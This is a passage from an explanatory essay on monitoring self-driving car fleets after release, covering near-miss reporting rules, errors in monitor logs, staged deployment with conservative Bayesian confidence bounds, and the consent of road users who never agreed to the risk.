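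The worst mistakes may not appear in the data as near misses. A car calculates time to collision only for objects it has detected. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian the car fails to detect, who has no recorded time to collision however close the car comes. The probability of missing a pedestrian is critical to safety, but a car can't measure it while driving. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as the perception model's uncertainty or conditions that affect detection, including time of day, weather and speed. Uncertainty is a weak substitute when the model makes a mistake with high confidence.

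Indicators seem more useful when each one tests a particular claim in the safety case, an approach that Schubert and colleagues also describe. The argument about low sun, for example, assumed that glare is no worse than a covered camera. A manufacturer could record how often the radar detects a vehicle in low sun while the system carries on as if the lane were empty. Even a few such cases would undermine the argument before anyone has crashed, and engineers could recognize this without knowing how many near misses to expect for each crash.

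European and US rules treat near misses differently. The European regulation's definition of a non-critical occurrence includes emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision, although its list of reportable events has no separate entry for them. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. This is reasonable while there is no agreed definition of a near miss, but it means the agency gets mandatory reports only after crashes.

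### Errors in the records

All these calculations assume the counts are correct. Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 study found that coarse logs can make a system look safer than it is, and it shows how much work a correct count takes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions to allow or overrule the driving software's plan, all made under similar conditions, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed a danger twice.

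To classify a monitor's decision, analysts have to know what the right one would have been. If the monitor allowed the plan, they can usually look at what happened next. If it intervened by braking, a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so they have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done and how other road users might have reacted. The result then depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in these judgements, so in practice the uncertainty is larger than they calculate.

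Suppose the log of 50,000 decisions records four errors but not what kind they were. The usual 95% upper bound on the rate of missed dangers is 6 per 100,000 decisions if all four were needless interventions, and 18 if all four were missed dangers. Both rates count every decision, and most decisions involve no danger, so they can be low even if the monitor misses a large share of the dangers that occur. If only 20 of the 50,000 decisions called for an intervention and the monitor missed two of them, it failed in a tenth of the cases that needed one.

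Other events never enter the records. A company can estimate how many by comparing two independent sources. Suppose its own software finds 40 cases of a car passing a stopped school bus, cameras on the buses find 30, and 20 cases appear in both. The software found two thirds of the cases on the bus cameras, so it presumably found about two thirds of all cases. That puts the total at about 60, with about 10 missing from both lists. If both sources tend to miss the same cases, for instance in fog, the true number is higher.

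The number of reported crashes can also rise because of more driving or better detection. If a fleet has twenty crashes instead of ten but has driven twice as far, its crash rate hasn't changed. NHTSA decided not to collect mileage under its order, though it can ask for mileage once it investigates. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies. This works well enough for finding individual defects, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order's reports alone.

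Outsiders may also lack the details that explain a crash. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its ODD. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) criticises this confidentiality. NHTSA still sees the information, but without the software version, an independent researcher can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.

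The manufacturer controls most of these records. It writes the event detector, employs the reviewers and knows the mileage. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on the San Francisco collision had left out that the taxi dragged the pedestrian. The omission came to light because there was video of the crash. A company that overlooks a minor event, or quietly narrows the definition of one, is much less likely to be caught.

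Several commenters on the American order wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, the news and complaints. Speed matters for a first report, but an authority could accept the report within five days and audit a random sample of the raw recordings later. The sample should include ordinary driving that the company did not flag, because that driving would contain any events the company missed.

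Fleet figures can also hide a fault in one car. IAMTS and CITA point out that automated systems are sensitive to the condition of their sensors. A camera knocked slightly out of line may make one car dangerous without visibly changing the rate for a fleet of 4,000. Regular inspections can find this fault, but they must continue for as long as the car is in use.

### Releasing a fleet in stages

A large fleet reveals faults sooner but also has more failures before engineers can repair them. If the cars fail once per 5 million miles on average and keep driving for the eight weeks a repair takes, the pilot, at 100,000 miles a week, will have an average of 0.16 further failures, and the fleet, at 4 million miles a week, will have 6.4. A manufacturer can reduce the harm by starting with a small fleet and expanding it only as long as the cars perform well.

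Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how much confidence this familiar practice justifies. Their method, *confidence bootstrapping*, uses the failure-free record so far to set a lower limit on the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. Salako and Muhammad summarise the method.

In a simple version of the idea, an assessor has confidence θ that the system will practically never cause a death over the distances in question. With probability 1 − θ it is worse, and nobody knows how much worse. The cars have driven some distance without a death and are about to drive the same distance again. The chance that they do so without a death is

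[θ + (1 − θ)s²] / [θ + (1 − θ)s]

where s is the chance that a bad system would have survived the first distance. A very dangerous system would almost certainly have killed someone already. One that is only slightly dangerous would probably get through the next stage too. The least favourable case lies in between, and the assessor uses that one, as always in conservative Bayesian inference.

With θ = 0.9, the worst value of s is 0.49. The clean record has then reduced the probability of a bad system from 10% to about 5%, and a bad one has a 51% chance of causing a death in the next stage, so the risk is at most 2.6%. The same reasoning works for shorter and longer stages:

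| Length of the next stage, compared with the distance already driven | Guaranteed chance of no death |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

A manufacturer that doubles its total distance at each stage needs ten stages to go from 1 million miles to about 1 billion. Before each stage, the assessor can guarantee a 97.4% chance of no deaths during that stage. This is much weaker than showing that the system is safer than human drivers, but it suits an authority's decision about whether to allow the next stage.

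The guarantee still depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from evidence gathered before release. It also weakens over long distances. Even a system that meets Zhao and colleagues' goal of a hundred times fewer deaths than human drivers has about a 10% chance of causing a death in a billion miles, which is too high to call "practically never." Any update that could change how the system drives also makes it uncertain how many of the earlier miles still count.

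The method also does not protect anyone during the first stage. Before the system has a driving record, the guarantee is only 90%, however short the stage is, because a bad system might fail in the first mile. Developers therefore begin with trained operators behind the wheel, although those miles are weaker evidence of how the car drives on its own.

American regulators have begun to allow self-driving vehicles onto the road in stages. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, which builds driverless taxis, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, although they do not meet several federal standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. These authorisations may matter more than the limit on vehicles. 2,500 cars each driving 40,000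 miles a year would cover 100 million miles, about the distance in which human drivers cause one death.

### People who never agreed to take part

Unlike the passenger in a driverless taxi, a cyclist beside it has not chosen to be involved. If the company learns about a fault because the taxi hits her, she has in effect served as a test subject. Medical researchers may not normally test a drug on people without their consent, even if the drug will probably save lives. Monitoring can look like an excuse for not getting consent, because it allows a company to release the taxi before finding its faults.

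When an authority accepts thinner evidence before release because it expects good monitoring afterwards, the monitoring is part of the reason the cyclist is exposed to risk. If the company would have released the cars anyway, her risk comes from the release alone. Without monitoring, she would then face the same danger and nobody would learn from it.

It is impossible to get consent from everyone on a street, and society does not require it when a 17-year-old starts to drive. Novices have more crashes than experienced drivers, and they improve by practising among people who never agreed to it. The comparison is limited because a novice endangers the people near one car, whereas the self-driving cars in a fleet all have the same faults.

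The comparison with human driving is a stronger reply. People who die in crashes with human drivers did not agree to that risk either, and delaying a safer system prolongs it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new system has half the human death rate and a 10% chance that it has five times that rate. Weighted by these probabilities, the first possibility prevents 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles and the second adds 0.44, so release slightly reduces expected deaths. But these averages don't show who bears the risk, which mattered for the children at bus stops.

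In this example, limiting the first stage to 1 million miles cuts the expected deaths from a bad system from 0.44 to 0.004. The company won't learn the death rate from so few miles, but it can find frequent faults and test the assumptions in its safety case. An authority can reasonably demand this limit even if it believes the system is probably safe, because releasing 100 cars to learn what 10 would show puts more people at risk for no benefit.

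Medical trials are also protected by an independent board that can end a trial under rules set in advance. A stop rule for driverless cars could pause the service when a sequential test reaches a threshold, such as R = 20, and stop it at once after any of a list of events, such as a car driving into a closed lane. The company and the authority would have to agree on the rule before release, because afterwards they could always find a reason to wait for more data.

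Few places have a fixed rule for when a problem found after release requires action. Waymo itself decided when to stop freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones, and California imposed its own ban only months later. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA will keep dealing with individual incidents through recalls and enforcement, which leaves the threshold for action open. Britain's power to suspend an authorisation could support a fixed rule if the government writes one.

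In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that threaten safety. This suggests what people expect in return for sharing the road, but it is no substitute for consent, since people can want to hear about a risk without accepting it. A government can decide on their behalf to allow a limited release, much as it decides who may drive, but it can defend that decision only if someone outside the company can see the results and has the power to stop the cars.
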